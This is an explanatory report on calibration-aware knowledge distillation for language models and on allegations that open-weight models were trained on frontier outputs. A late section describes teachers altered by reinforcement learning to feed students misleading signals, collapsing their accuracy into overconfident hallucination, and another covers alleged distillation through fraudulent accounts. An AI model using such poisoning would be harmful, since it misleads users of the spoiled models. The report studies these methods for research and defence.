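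Brown and Russell set $\alpha$ to 0.7. Their student was an 86-million-parameter classifier, which picks an option and writes no text.

| Model | Mean confidence (%) | Accuracy (%) | Overconfidence gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.5 | 44.7 | 29.8 |
| Student taught by the teacher's probabilities | 48 | 26.6 | 21.4 |
| Probe | 52 | 50.3 | 1.7 |
| Student taught by the probe | 35.5 | 29.4 | 6.1 |

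The probe clearly gave the student a better confidence signal, but the probe was also trained on the correct answers, so some of its advantage probably came from those labels. Both students were barely better than random guessing, which would score 20%. A student that close to chance should have low confidence, and a small average gap doesn't show that it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

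The probe barely improved accuracy. Training on the correct answers alone gave 29.3% accuracy on the algebra problems and beat the probe on two of the other three benchmarks. Fine-tuning raised the teacher's accuracy to 52.3%, but a student trained on its probabilities still reached only 27.8%.

### Deciding when to trust the teacher

Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty (2026), in *Distilling What Matters*, use the teacher's ordinary probabilities but change how the student learns from them at each token. Their method, CaRE-KD, gives both models a confidence score:

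$$c(p) = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log |V|}$$

$H(p)$ is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. A score of 1 means complete certainty, and 0 means that every token is equally likely. The loss combines the two directions of KL divergence:

$$L = g\,D_{\text{KL}}(p_T \,\|\, p_S) + (1-g)\,D_{\text{KL}}(p_S \,\|\, p_T)$$

In the simplest version, $g$ is 1 if the teacher is at least as confident as the student and 0 otherwise. Training therefore pushes the student to cover all the teacher's likely outputs when $g$ is 1, and to concentrate on fewer of them when the teacher is less confident than the student.

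A smoother version lets $g$ vary continuously, but the loss can then contain a term that pushes the student to be more confident even when the teacher is unsure. This happens, for example, if the teacher splits its probability evenly between 1912 and 1921 as a painter's year of birth, and the student puts 0.9 on 1921. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, however, this push is several hundred times weaker than the pull towards the teacher's even split, so it should do little harm here.

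A separate rule skips a batch of examples when the teacher's uncertainty is unusually high and the student's isn't. To measure uncertainty, the software runs each model several times with random parts switched off and checks how much its predictions vary. This added 42% to training time on general instructions and about 170% on code.

A language model graded the students' answers for factuality on a scale of 0 to 100. CaRE-KD had the best average for three of five teacher–student pairs. With a small GPT-2 student, for example, it averaged 21.0, against 19.5 for the next-best method. For the other two pairs, it was 1.5 and 1.7 points behind the best alternative. Sengupta and colleagues describe it as "never bad" rather than always best, which seems fair.

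They also conclude that their students are better calibrated. Their main evidence is that the students' predictions disagreed much less between runs than the teacher's did. On one set of instructions, the average disagreement score was 0.077 for the students and 0.52 for the teacher. But a student can make the same mistake every time, so consistent predictions aren't necessarily accurate.

### Asking the teacher several times

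A developer who can't see the teacher's probabilities can estimate them by asking the same question repeatedly. Cui and Pei train the student on all $k$ sampled answers, $y_1$ to $y_k$:

$$L_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p_S(y_i \mid x)$$

If the teacher assigns a probability of 0.7 to 1912 and 0.3 to 1921, five samples will all give the same year only about 17% of the time, so the student will usually be trained on both answers.

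Cui and Pei also propose two refinements, which are easiest to explain for numerical answers. Averaging replaces the $k$ answers with their mean, $\mu_T$. If individual answers have variance $\sigma^2$, their mean has variance $\sigma^2/k$, so the training target is less noisy. Variance-weighting also uses the mean of the student's own answers, $\mu_S$, and gives more weight to whichever model varies less:

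$$\hat{y} = w_T\,\mu_T + w_S\,\mu_S, \qquad w_T = \frac{1/\sigma_T^2}{1/\sigma_T^2 + 1/\sigma_S^2}, \qquad w_S = 1 - w_T$$

If the teacher's variance is 1 and the student's is 4, the teacher gets a weight of 0.8 and the student 0.2. Cui and Pei prove that these weights give the target the lowest possible variance, but the target can still be wrong. Becker and colleagues' student gave the same wrong figure for dark matter all ten times. Because its answers had no variance, this formula would give no weight to a teacher whose answers varied even slightly around the right figure.

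Cui and Pei tested the methods on the same biomedical questions, again with a GPT-2 teacher and smaller students. The table shows how similar the student's answers were to the reference answers on average, and what share of the differences in the student's variability the teacher's variability explained.

| Training answers | Similarity to reference | Variability explained by the teacher |
|---|---|---|
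| One per question | 0.319 | 7.1% |
| Five per question | 0.353 | 13.8% |
| Five, with averaging | 0.365 | 14.4% |
| Five, with variance-weighting | 0.365 | 15.2% |

About three-quarters of the improvement in similarity came from using five answers. Variance-weighting did no better than averaging for similarity. Using five answers also roughly doubled how well the student's uncertainty tracked the teacher's, but only to the level of a student trained on reference answers with no teacher (15.1%).

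Cui and Pei present the results as a reduction in hallucination, but they measured text similarity and did not count false statements. Two sentences that differ only in a person's year of birth would probably score as nearly identical. Both models are very small and date from 2019, so the results may not apply to current ones.

### Why the teacher's certainty doesn't fit the student

Even unlimited sampling would measure only the teacher's uncertainty. If the teacher is certain of a date, all its answers will agree, even if the student has never encountered that date.

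A student that copies a teacher's stated confidence will therefore be overconfident, even if the teacher is well calibrated. In the earlier example of a hundred questions, where the teacher knew 90 answers and the student 40, the student's confidence would exceed its accuracy by 50 points. A better teacher would widen this gap unless the student improved by as much.

Lowering the student's stated confidence to match its overall accuracy would only partly solve the problem. The teacher is equally confident about all 90 of its answers, but the student knows only 40 of them. The student could say it was "44% sure" of every answer and be right on average, but it still couldn't tell a user which 40 to rely on. The teacher's confidence doesn't distinguish those 40 from the rest, so that information has to come from the student's own performance.

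### Using the student's own success rate

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang and colleagues propose a method called CaOPD, short for calibration-aware on-policy distillation. As in their other experiments, the teacher is the same model as the student but also sees a demonstration or a correct solution. The student first makes $K$ attempts at each question without this help, and software checks them. Its success rate is:

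$$\hat{\mu}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(x, a_k)$$

$R(x, a_k)$ is 1 if attempt $a_k$ at question $x$ is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Suppose the student makes eight attempts and three are right, a success rate of 0.375. The student then writes another attempt, which ends with "Confidence: 0.95". The software replaces 0.95 with 0.375. It also changes the demonstration that the teacher sees, replacing "Confidence: 1.0" with "Confidence: 0.375". The teacher then scores the revised attempt token by token, as in ordinary on-policy distillation.

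The student states its confidence after its reasoning, so the teacher scores the reasoning almost exactly as it would have without the change. The student learns how to answer from the better-informed teacher and how certain to be from its own success rate. The software measures that rate again as the student improves, which avoids the outdated labels that can make a filtered student decline to answer too often.

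Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of the true success rate. Three successes out of eight are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 9% to 76%. These errors should partly cancel over many similar questions, but with a single attempt every label is 0 or 1, so the student never sees an intermediate level of confidence. Zhang and colleagues tried between 1 and 32 attempts and found that four or fewer left the model overconfident, while more than eight added little.

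The success rate also applies to the question as a whole, not to a particular answer. In the example, the student learns to state 0.375 whether its latest attempt is right or wrong. It can learn from this label that a question is hard for it, but not how to recognise which of its attempts succeeded.

### How well it worked

The table compares self-distillation from a demonstration (SDFT) with the same method after adding CaOPD. A negative gap means that the model was underconfident.

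| Model and task | Accuracy (%) | Overconfidence gap (points) | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 49.1 → 50.0 | 48.1 → −11.8 | 0.486 → 0.266 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 67.6 → 70.6 | 32.0 → −0.7 | 0.321 → 0.228 |
| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | 45.2 → 44.8 | 43.0 → 8.1 | 0.429 → 0.176 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 67.6 → 72.1 | 30.5 → 17.0 | 0.304 → 0.177 |

Calibration improved considerably in all four cases, and accuracy barely changed. Qwen3's gap of −0.7 on tool use makes the result look better than it was, because its calibration error was still 0.228. Overconfidence of about 11 points on some answers was therefore cancelling out underconfidence of about 12 points on others. The confidence statements became useful for ranking answers. The chance that a right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one rose from 0.085 to 0.555, with ties counted as failures.

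CaOPD improved calibration much less when the student was tested outside the field it trained in. Zhang and colleagues argue that the model learns a general skill of judging its own certainty. They emphasise a Qwen3 model trained on tool use and tested on chemistry, which had a calibration error of 0.358, compared with 0.599 without CaOPD. But when Qwen3 was trained on chemistry and tested on tool use, its mean confidence was 95.4% and its accuracy 64.7%, almost the same gap as before any distillation. Olmo was overconfident by 32 to 37 points, whether it trained on chemistry and was tested on tool use or the reverse. The student seems to have learned mostly how often it succeeds at the kind of task it trained on.

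The method needs to check the student's attempts, which is difficult for open-ended questions. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested a version that counts how often the student agrees with a teacher that has seen the correct answer. If the student gives the same wrong date eight times and the teacher gives the right one, the student's confidence label is 0. If the label measured only how often the student agreed with itself, it would be 1. For Qwen3, this version had calibration errors of 0.271 on chemistry and 0.240 on tool use, only slightly worse than with a proper checker. A teacher that hadn't seen the correct answer would make more mistakes, so the labels would probably be less accurate.

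### Rewarding calibration directly

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model how certain to be, by including its stated confidence in the reward. A simple version subtracts a Brier penalty from the usual reward for a right answer:

$$r = Y - (c - Y)^2$$

$Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. A model that is right with probability $p$ maximizes its expected reward by honestly stating $c = p$.

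Zhang and colleagues compared two methods of this general kind, RLCR and CAR, with ordinary reinforcement learning (GRPO). They also tested CaOPD with SDPO, in which the teacher sees one of the model's own successful attempts. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, then expected calibration error.

| Method | Qwen3, chemistry | Qwen3, tool use | Olmo, chemistry | Olmo, tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
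| GRPO | 74.5 / 0.169 | 65.7 / 0.304 | 59.7 / 0.353 | 68.4 / 0.286 |
| RLCR | 65.8 / 0.143 | 61.9 / 0.175 | 53.4 / 0.229 | 60.6 / 0.214 |
| CAR | 61.6 / 0.151 | 60.2 / 0.181 | 50.8 / 0.243 | 58.4 / 0.230 |
| SDPO | 80.6 / 0.157 | 66.2 / 0.298 | 63.0 / 0.286 | 68.0 / 0.314 |
| SDPO with CaOPD | 80.3 / 0.141 | 70.9 / 0.133 | 64.0 / 0.241 | 67.6 / 0.180 |

Both calibration rewards reduced calibration error, but RLCR's accuracy was 4 to 9 points below GRPO's and CAR's was 5 to 13 points below. CaOPD kept nearly all of SDPO's accuracy and had a lower calibration error than RLCR in three of the four cases.

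Zhang and colleagues think that the rewards make models too cautious. The formula above suggests another possible reason. A right answer earns $1-(1-c)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-c^2$, a difference of $2c$. A model that honestly states 10% confidence therefore gains only 0.2 by being right, compared with 1 under the ordinary reward, so training may improve it less on hard questions. But the comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, and different settings might reduce the problem.

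A similar penalty can work without reinforcement learning. *ConfTuner* (2025) penalises each possible confidence statement by its squared distance from the outcome, weighted by the probability the model gives that statement. If the answer is right two times in three, the loss is lowest when the model outputs "67%".

### An independent test

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to teach a four-billion-parameter Gemma model its own success rate without a stronger teacher, and published the plan in advance. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. The training text gave the model's most common answer to each question and a confidence between 5% and 95%, depending on how many of the ten answers were right.

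The planned version failed. Cacioli had kept only the questions on which the most common answer was correct, so that the model wouldn't train on wrong answers. Nearly all the remaining examples had high confidence, and the model learned to be confident about everything.

Cacioli then trained the model on all 2,000 questions, with much better results. The chance that a right answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counted as half, rose from 0.554, barely better than a coin toss, to 0.774. When Cacioli shuffled the confidence labels between questions, the figure was 0.501, so the gain depended on labels that matched the model's own performance.

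The model almost always stated one of two confidence levels. On 1,000 new questions, it stated 95% confidence for 498 answers, of which 77.1% were right, and 5% for 494, of which 22.3% were right. Average confidence and accuracy were both about 50%, but the individual confidence statements were off by about 18 points. The training labels may explain this, since the model had got all ten attempts right or all ten wrong on 85% of the training questions.

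The student's accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. Training on wrong answers is probably not the cause, because accuracy fell by the same amount in the version trained without them. The new confidence statements could still be worth the lost accuracy. Per 1,000 questions, a user who keeps only the answers marked 95% confident gets about 384 right and 114 wrong, compared with 572 right and 428 wrong from the original model. That is an improvement if a wrong answer does more than about 0.6 times as much harm as a right one does good.

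Cacioli changed the method after the planned version failed, so the positive result needs replication. It does agree with CaOPD's finding that a small model can learn something about its own reliability from its success rate.

### Reading the student's internal state

Probes that read a student's internal state may offer another way to measure its certainty, besides repeated attempts. Before training, the stated confidence of Cacioli's model had a ranking score of 0.554, while probes scored between 0.619 and 0.837. The model's internal state contained information about its likely mistakes that was missing from its stated confidence.

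*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes calibrating a probe on a reasoning model's internal state, then fine-tuning the model to state the probe's reading as its confidence. PROBE-KD probes the teacher instead. Probing the student is better suited to cases where the teacher and student know different things, because the signal comes from the model that will answer.

A probe may not fully solve CaOPD's problem with different answers to the same question. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* cites evidence that a model's internal states are only a weak guide to which of its own sampled responses is correct. They may mostly reflect how hard the question is.

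Developers can also combine training with sampling several answers at the time of use. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests this with a fine-tuning method called CalibSFT. The software takes the most common answer and averages the confidence the model stated each time it gave that answer. CalibSFT reduced calibration error from 17.6 to 9.7 percentage points on familiar kinds of question and from 30.5 to 18.2 on unfamiliar ones. This approach requires generating several answers to each question, which CaOPD avoids by sampling during training.

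### Acting on doubt

An accurate confidence statement doesn't by itself prevent mistakes. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can have a good calibration score and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never affects what it writes.

In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a user asked for the text of Proverbs 18:24, and the model had to choose a function and its inputs. The ordinary student added a Bible version and a language that the user hadn't specified, and stated a confidence of 1.00. The answer key counted the additions as wrong. The CaOPD student made the same kind of mistake but stated a confidence of 0.10. This was much more honest, but the function call would still have gone ahead unless other software stopped it.

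A developer can set a confidence threshold below which the system declines or asks for help. Under Kang and colleagues' scoring with no penalty for abstaining, the threshold is 60%, so a student that states 37.5% confidence should abstain. A threshold works only if the stated confidence is accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a small student could answer when it is confident and pass other questions to a larger model. Their smallest CaOPD student was right about 58% of the time but stated an average confidence of about 30%, so it would probably hand over many questions it could answer.

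### What each method needs

A developer who can only read a stronger model's text can't use methods that need its probabilities or internal state. The developer can still sample several answers, though each one costs money. They can also use methods that measure the student, because they have full access to that model.

CaOPD is a less obvious case because a separate teacher would have to provide its probabilities for the student's tokens. But in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the student was its own teacher, and a chatbot's answer could serve as the demonstration it sees. That answer could also replace the answer key, although any mistakes in it would then affect the confidence labels. None of these experiments used a larger model's answers for both purposes.

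| Method | Teacher's probabilities | Internal states | Repeated samples | Way to check answers | Possible with text-only access to the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed distillation | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| CaRE-KD | Yes | No | Repeated runs of both models | No | No |
| PROBE-KD | No | Teacher's | No | Yes, except in one variant | No |
| Several answers, with or without averaging | No | No | Teacher's | No | Yes |
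| Variance-weighting | No | No | Teacher's and student's | No | Yes |
| CaOPD with a separate teacher | Yes | No | Student's | Yes, or a reference answer | No |
| CaOPD with the student as its own teacher | Student's only | No | Student's | Yes, or a reference answer | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on the student's success rate | No | No | Student's | Yes | Yes |
| ConfTuner | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stating the reading of a probe | No | Student's | No | Yes, to calibrate the probe | Yes |
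| Calibration rewards | No | No | Student's | Yes | Yes |

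## What does this mean for open-weight models built on frontier outputs?

Several developers have described training open-weight models on the outputs of frontier systems, and US agencies accuse six Chinese companies of doing so on a much larger scale without permission. Neither the disclosures nor the accusations show how this affected the models' honesty. Earlier experiments give good reason to expect some harm, mainly in small models, but measuring it requires comparing a model with its earlier version. Anyone can do that if the developer releases both versions.

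### What developers have disclosed

Developers' own papers are the most reliable evidence that open-weight models are trained on frontier outputs. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes several. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. In 2025, researchers at Alibaba, which develops Qwen, described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

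These papers describe particular experiments, so they don't establish what went into the main Qwen releases. The training of the models distilled from R1 is also well documented, but DeepSeek owned R1. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls distillation authorised if it happens within one company or under an open model's permissive licence.

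OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms require permission. Breaking these terms isn't necessarily illegal. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global (2026) that neither US nor Chinese law defines distillation clearly enough to support a lawsuit.

### What the frontier laboratories allege

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. For comparison, DeepSeek used 800,000 samples to train the smaller models it distilled from R1. Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other firms.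 Outsiders can't easily check this evidence, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how many the companies used for training.

OpenAI made similar accusations in the same month. Mahmood, a witness before a US House committee, quoted an OpenAI memo that named DeepSeek among the companies involved. In September 2026, three US agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. Caixin Global reports that the agencies accused DeepSeek of using such data to train R1, and Moonshot of using GPT-4o's outputs for Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5's for Kimi K3.

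*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce called the US accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, points out that the ministry had earlier responded to the claims about Kimi K3 by both denying that Chinese companies had distilled US models and arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries.

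The accusation against Moonshot's Kimi K3 was especially uncertain at first. In July, OpenAI's president said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). Outside researchers also pointed to a lack of evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). By the end of September, OpenAI was accusing Moonshot of distillation on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

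At least some of these companies probably trained on US models' outputs. Toner (2026), a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, told a Senate committee that there was strong evidence of this. How much the companies gained is much less clear. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was one of several factors.

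### What the allegations would mean for honesty

According to Anthropic, the three companies mostly wanted Claude's abilities in coding, tool use and multi-step reasoning. These abilities are largely methods, which transfer better than facts. If the allegations are true, the more likely problem is that the resulting models answer when they should ask for missing information. The 70B model distilled from R1 and s1.1 both became much worse at asking for it after training on worked solutions.

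Anthropic also alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers so that the scores could guide reinforcement learning. This could be better for honesty than copying Claude's answers, because a more knowledgeable grader can catch the student model's false statements. The effect would depend largely on whether the scoring penalised guesses.

If the US agencies are right that R1 was trained on a US model's outputs, the smaller models trained on R1's outputs are two steps removed from that US model. R1 may have learned to answer some questions that only the US model could answer correctly, and its guesses would then have become training labels for the smaller models. DeepSeek's filtering would have removed many wrong answers in mathematics, where software can check them, but checking a statement of fact is harder.

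The accusers also warn about lost safeguards. Anthropic considers it unlikely that illicitly distilled models keep the protections against misuse. The White House claims that such distillation can strip away guardrails meant to keep a model "truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The evidence on this is mixed. A student can learn its teacher's refusals, as Gudibande and colleagues' student model did, but the teacher's text doesn't show it when to admit ignorance. A student trained on the same text with permission would learn the same habits.

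### Looking for a teacher in a model's answers

When a developer discloses nothing, researchers can look for similarities between its model and a possible teacher. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rate how closely other models' answers resembled GPT-4o's in style, logic and content. On a scale of 1 to 5, an earlier version of GPT-4o scored 4.24, Qwen-Max 4.17, DeepSeek-V3 4.10 and Llama 3.1 70B 3.63.

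A high similarity score is weak evidence of distillation, because two models may give similar answers when both are right or when both trained on the same public text, which includes many ChatGPT conversations. Lee and colleagues did show that copying can raise the score. When they fine-tuned a 7B Qwen model on the evaluation data itself, its score on one set of prompts was 3.55 after one pass through the data and 4.22 after three.

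Chen and Du (2026) propose a better-controlled test in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*. They train some models on a known teacher's reasoning and others only on reference answers, then measure how well each predicts the teacher's reasoning. If a suspect model predicts it much better than the independently trained models do, it probably learned from that teacher. In a small trial with a 7B Qwen teacher and 3B Llama students, the test detected every distilled model at a significance level of 0.02, which should limit false alarms to about 2%.

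Real cases would be harder to audit. The auditor may not know which model the suspect model started from or what else it was trained on, and the suspect may have picked up some of the teacher's text from the web. The test also needs the probabilities that the suspect gives to the teacher's tokens. Anyone can compute these for an open-weight model, but a company that offers only a chatbot can withhold them.

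### Students that give their teacher's name

A student can also learn to make false statements about itself. "I am ChatGPT, made by OpenAI" is true when ChatGPT writes it and false when a student does, but the training loss rewards the student for repeating it. A teacher with a search tool might also truthfully write "I searched the web for this", and a student without one could learn to write the same thing.

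*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found that seven of 27 models (26%) misdescribed themselves, which it calls identity confusion. One example is Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek. Spark appeared to say that OpenAI had developed it, and when a user asked for technical details of its service, it gave a link to OpenAI's. iFlytek denied that Spark was a rebranded ChatGPT and blamed common training data. The paper's definition also covers false claims about abilities, such as a general-purpose model saying it can make medical diagnoses. These are probably more dangerous to users than a wrong name.

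Li and colleagues compared the models' outputs and concluded that the cause was hallucination, since models that claimed the same identity wrote quite differently. That is good evidence that one product wasn't secretly running another company's model, but it doesn't rule out distillation, because a student trained on some of a teacher's answers can still write differently from the teacher.

A model that identifies itself as another model wasn't necessarily trained on that model's outputs. GPT-4 has called itself GPT-3, perhaps because its training text mentioned the older model far more often. Google's Gemini-Pro has said in Chinese that it was Baidu's Wenxin. A model built from another company's open weights may also give the original model's name, even if its developer used none of the original's outputs.

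*Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models (26.8%) still named the wrong developer. Five claimed to come from OpenAI, four from DeepSeek and four from Anthropic, with some naming more than one. The 11 included models from the Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, and the French company Mistral, so identity confusion isn't confined to Chinese models. The rate is close to Li and colleagues', but the two studies tested different models in different ways, so they don't establish a trend.

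Lee and colleagues compared base models with versions tuned as assistants. They asked each model about its origins in many different ways, some designed to get past its usual answers. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the model falsely claimed another known identity.

| Model | Base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.8 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 17.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 21.1 | 0.0 |
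| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28.8 | 8.2 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that base models show more distillation than tuned ones. A simpler explanation is that nobody has yet trained a base model to describe itself, so it continues the conversation with names that are common in its training text. If so, tuning on a few correct self-descriptions could fix most of the misidentification, whether or not the model was trained on another model's outputs.

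False statements about identity are among the easier ones to correct, because the builder knows the model's name, maker and tools and can write the right labels without any probing. But correcting those labels doesn't fix invented dates or drug interactions. In Li and colleagues' survey, identity confusion lowered users' trust more than logical errors did. A builder who fixes only the name may therefore remove a useful warning sign while leaving other false statements in place.

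### Comparing hallucination rates

Tests from 2026 show large differences between open-weight and proprietary models. In Robertson and colleagues' test, for example, models of 8 to 32 billion parameters were more than four times as likely as large proprietary models to write about subjects they didn't recognise. These results matter to anyone choosing a model, but they don't show that distillation caused the gap.

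A simple model separates what a system knows from how it behaves when it doesn't know. Let $k$ be the share of questions it can answer and $a$ the share of the remaining questions on which it abstains. If it answers correctly whenever it can, and every guess is wrong, its share of false answers is:

$$F = (1-k)(1-a)$$

Suppose a proprietary model can correctly answer 80% of questions and abstains on half of the rest, so it gives false answers to 10%. A small open-weight model that can correctly answer 40% and also abstains on half of the rest gives false answers to 30%, although it is equally good at detecting questions it can't answer. If training on a teacher's answers then lowers the small model's abstention rate on those questions from 50% to 20%, it gives false answers to 48% of all questions.

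A leaderboard would show only the proprietary model's 10% and the student's 48%. Of that 38-point gap, 20 points would come from missing knowledge and 18 from distillation, but nobody could separate the two without testing the small model as it was before distillation.

Comparing models of similar size isn't enough to isolate the effect of distillation. In the same test, Llama 3.1 8B abstained far more often than Gemma 2 9B, although the two seemed to know about as much. Google trained Gemma 2 9B by logit distillation from a larger model, which could explain the gap, but the models also differ in their pretraining text, later tuning and reward signals, any of which could affect how often they abstain.

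Şenol and colleagues used questions that no model could answer from memory, which removes most of the effect of knowledge on the scores. The models' scores still differed widely, which suggests that developers can influence how restrained a model is, whatever its size. The results don't show which part of the training made the difference.

### Teachers altered to spoil their students

A model's owner can also deliberately make distillation fail. Zhan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to alter teachers so that they still answered questions well but gave misleading training signals to other models. The table shows the percentage of questions that Qwen models answered correctly in mathematics, everyday knowledge (CSQA) and a broad set of harder questions (MMLU-Pro). The student has 1.7 billion parameters and its teacher has 8 billion.

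| Model | Mathematics | CSQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, original | 62.5 | 83.7 | 65.5 |
| Teacher, altered | 65.1 | 83.9 | 68.3 |
| Student before distillation | 52.6 | 74.4 | 29.7 |
| Student of the original teacher | 50.2 | 74.0 | 45.7 |
| Student of the altered teacher | 21.5 | 26.3 | 12.3 |

The altered teacher performed slightly better than the original, while its student did little better than random guessing on the two multiple-choice tests. Gemma models showed a similar pattern.

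Zhan and colleagues examined questions that the students had usually answered correctly before distillation but got wrong afterward. One common failure was overconfident hallucination: fluent but false answers, especially to factual questions. Other students reached the right answer and then replaced it with a wrong one, or repeated the same few words.

These students all learned from deliberately altered teachers, so the results don't show that ordinary distillation does this much damage. As the table shows, the original teacher's student kept most of its ability and improved considerably on MMLU-Pro. Zhan and colleagues identified the failures by reading outputs, with help from a language model, and didn't report how often overconfident hallucination occurred. They suspect that rewarding the teacher for right answers encouraged it to guess, and that the student learned to guess from it.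 The student probably didn't lack the knowledge, since it had answered the same questions correctly before.

The protection may not work for a commercial chatbot. In the main experiments, the students learned from the altered teacher's token probabilities, but someone copying a chatbot usually has only its text. Altering a teacher can also make it less useful to legitimate users. When Zhan and colleagues altered the Qwen teacher using only mathematics problems, its MMLU-Pro score fell from 65.5% to 48.2%. The Gemma teacher kept its score.

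Reversing the technique's aim produced teachers that were easier to learn from. A student of such a Qwen teacher scored 61.5% in mathematics and 54.6% on MMLU-Pro, both higher than with any ordinary training method in the comparison. A model's owner could therefore use the same technique to help the students it approves of.

### Protecting a model or protecting its users

The owner of an expensive model has a legitimate interest in stopping competitors from copying it. But if a spoiled student model reaches the public, it will mostly mislead users who had no part in the copying and may not know that it was trained on another model's outputs. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse such methods to spread hallucination and misinformation.

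A complete collapse is probably less dangerous than a partial one. A developer would notice a student that scores 26% on everyday knowledge and discard it. A student that keeps its mathematics and programming scores but invents more facts could pass the developer's tests and go into use. Zhan and colleagues didn't try to create a student like that, but an owner considering this kind of defence should check whether it produces one.

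Withholding token probabilities involves a milder trade-off. It makes copying harder, but models trained without permission then learn from text alone, which carries the least information about the teacher model's uncertainty. This is a reason for owners to offer probabilities to licensed developers, though not a strong reason to give them to competitors.

Fingerprinting seems to offer a better balance. A model's owner designs its outputs to leave a detectable trace in any model trained on them, then uses the trace to enforce its licence. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) argues that reliable detection could encourage owners to keep releasing models and offering access to them. A fingerprint doesn't need to make the student less accurate, although its effect on the student's honesty would still need testing. Anthropic says it is developing safeguards that make its outputs less useful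 for illicit distillation without making Claude worse for customers. Those safeguards could work by fingerprinting or by making students less accurate, and the two methods would affect the students' users very differently.

### What builders, owners and users can do

Builders can help users see where to expect problems by disclosing the teacher, its version, the kind of data it produced and the model that the student started from. For example, a student trained on a chatbot's factual answers should be tested on recall, and one trained on worked solutions should be tested on questions with missing information. Terms of use that restrict distillation discourage this disclosure, because a builder who names the teacher may also be admitting to a breach of contract. The teacher's owner could reduce the problem by licensing some distillation on condition that the builder names the teacher and publishes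 honesty tests.

The most useful test is to give the student and its base model the same questions and count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. A raw base model may not have learned to abstain in conversation, so an ordinary assistant made from the same base is often a better comparison. Training a third version on the base model's own answers would help separate the teacher's effect from that of fine-tuning in general.

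A test of whether the student gives more false answers than its base model doesn't have to be large. If the base model gives false answers to 30% of questions and the student to 40%, about 350 questions per model give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 30% to 35% takes about 1,400 per model. The questions should include facts of varying obscurity, invented entities and problems that lack a necessary detail. A few should ask about the student's maker and tools. Chat ratings are a poor substitute, since raters tend to prefer a confident style.

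Builders should also calibrate the student after distillation, because its success rate on each kind of question will have changed. Several methods work without access to the teacher's probabilities, including training the student to state how often its own attempts succeed. Builders should finally test the student on unfamiliar subjects, since this kind of calibration has often failed to carry over.

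Users have fewer options, but they can avoid relying on a model's memory by supplying a trustworthy document with each question. For high-stakes work, they can also test the model on a few hundred questions from their own field. What a model says about its maker or abilities is poor evidence, and the developer's documentation is a better source.

### The case for open weights

Open weights make false statements easier to measure and correct. Researchers can read a model's token probabilities, probe its internal state and train it further without asking the developer. Much of the evidence on honesty in distilled models comes from such work on Qwen and Llama. Releasing copies from each stage of training also helps. Kirichenko and colleagues tested these copies of the Tülu 3 models and found that supervised fine-tuning had reduced abstention. With a closed model, outsiders can usually see only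 the final product, and the owner can change it without notice.

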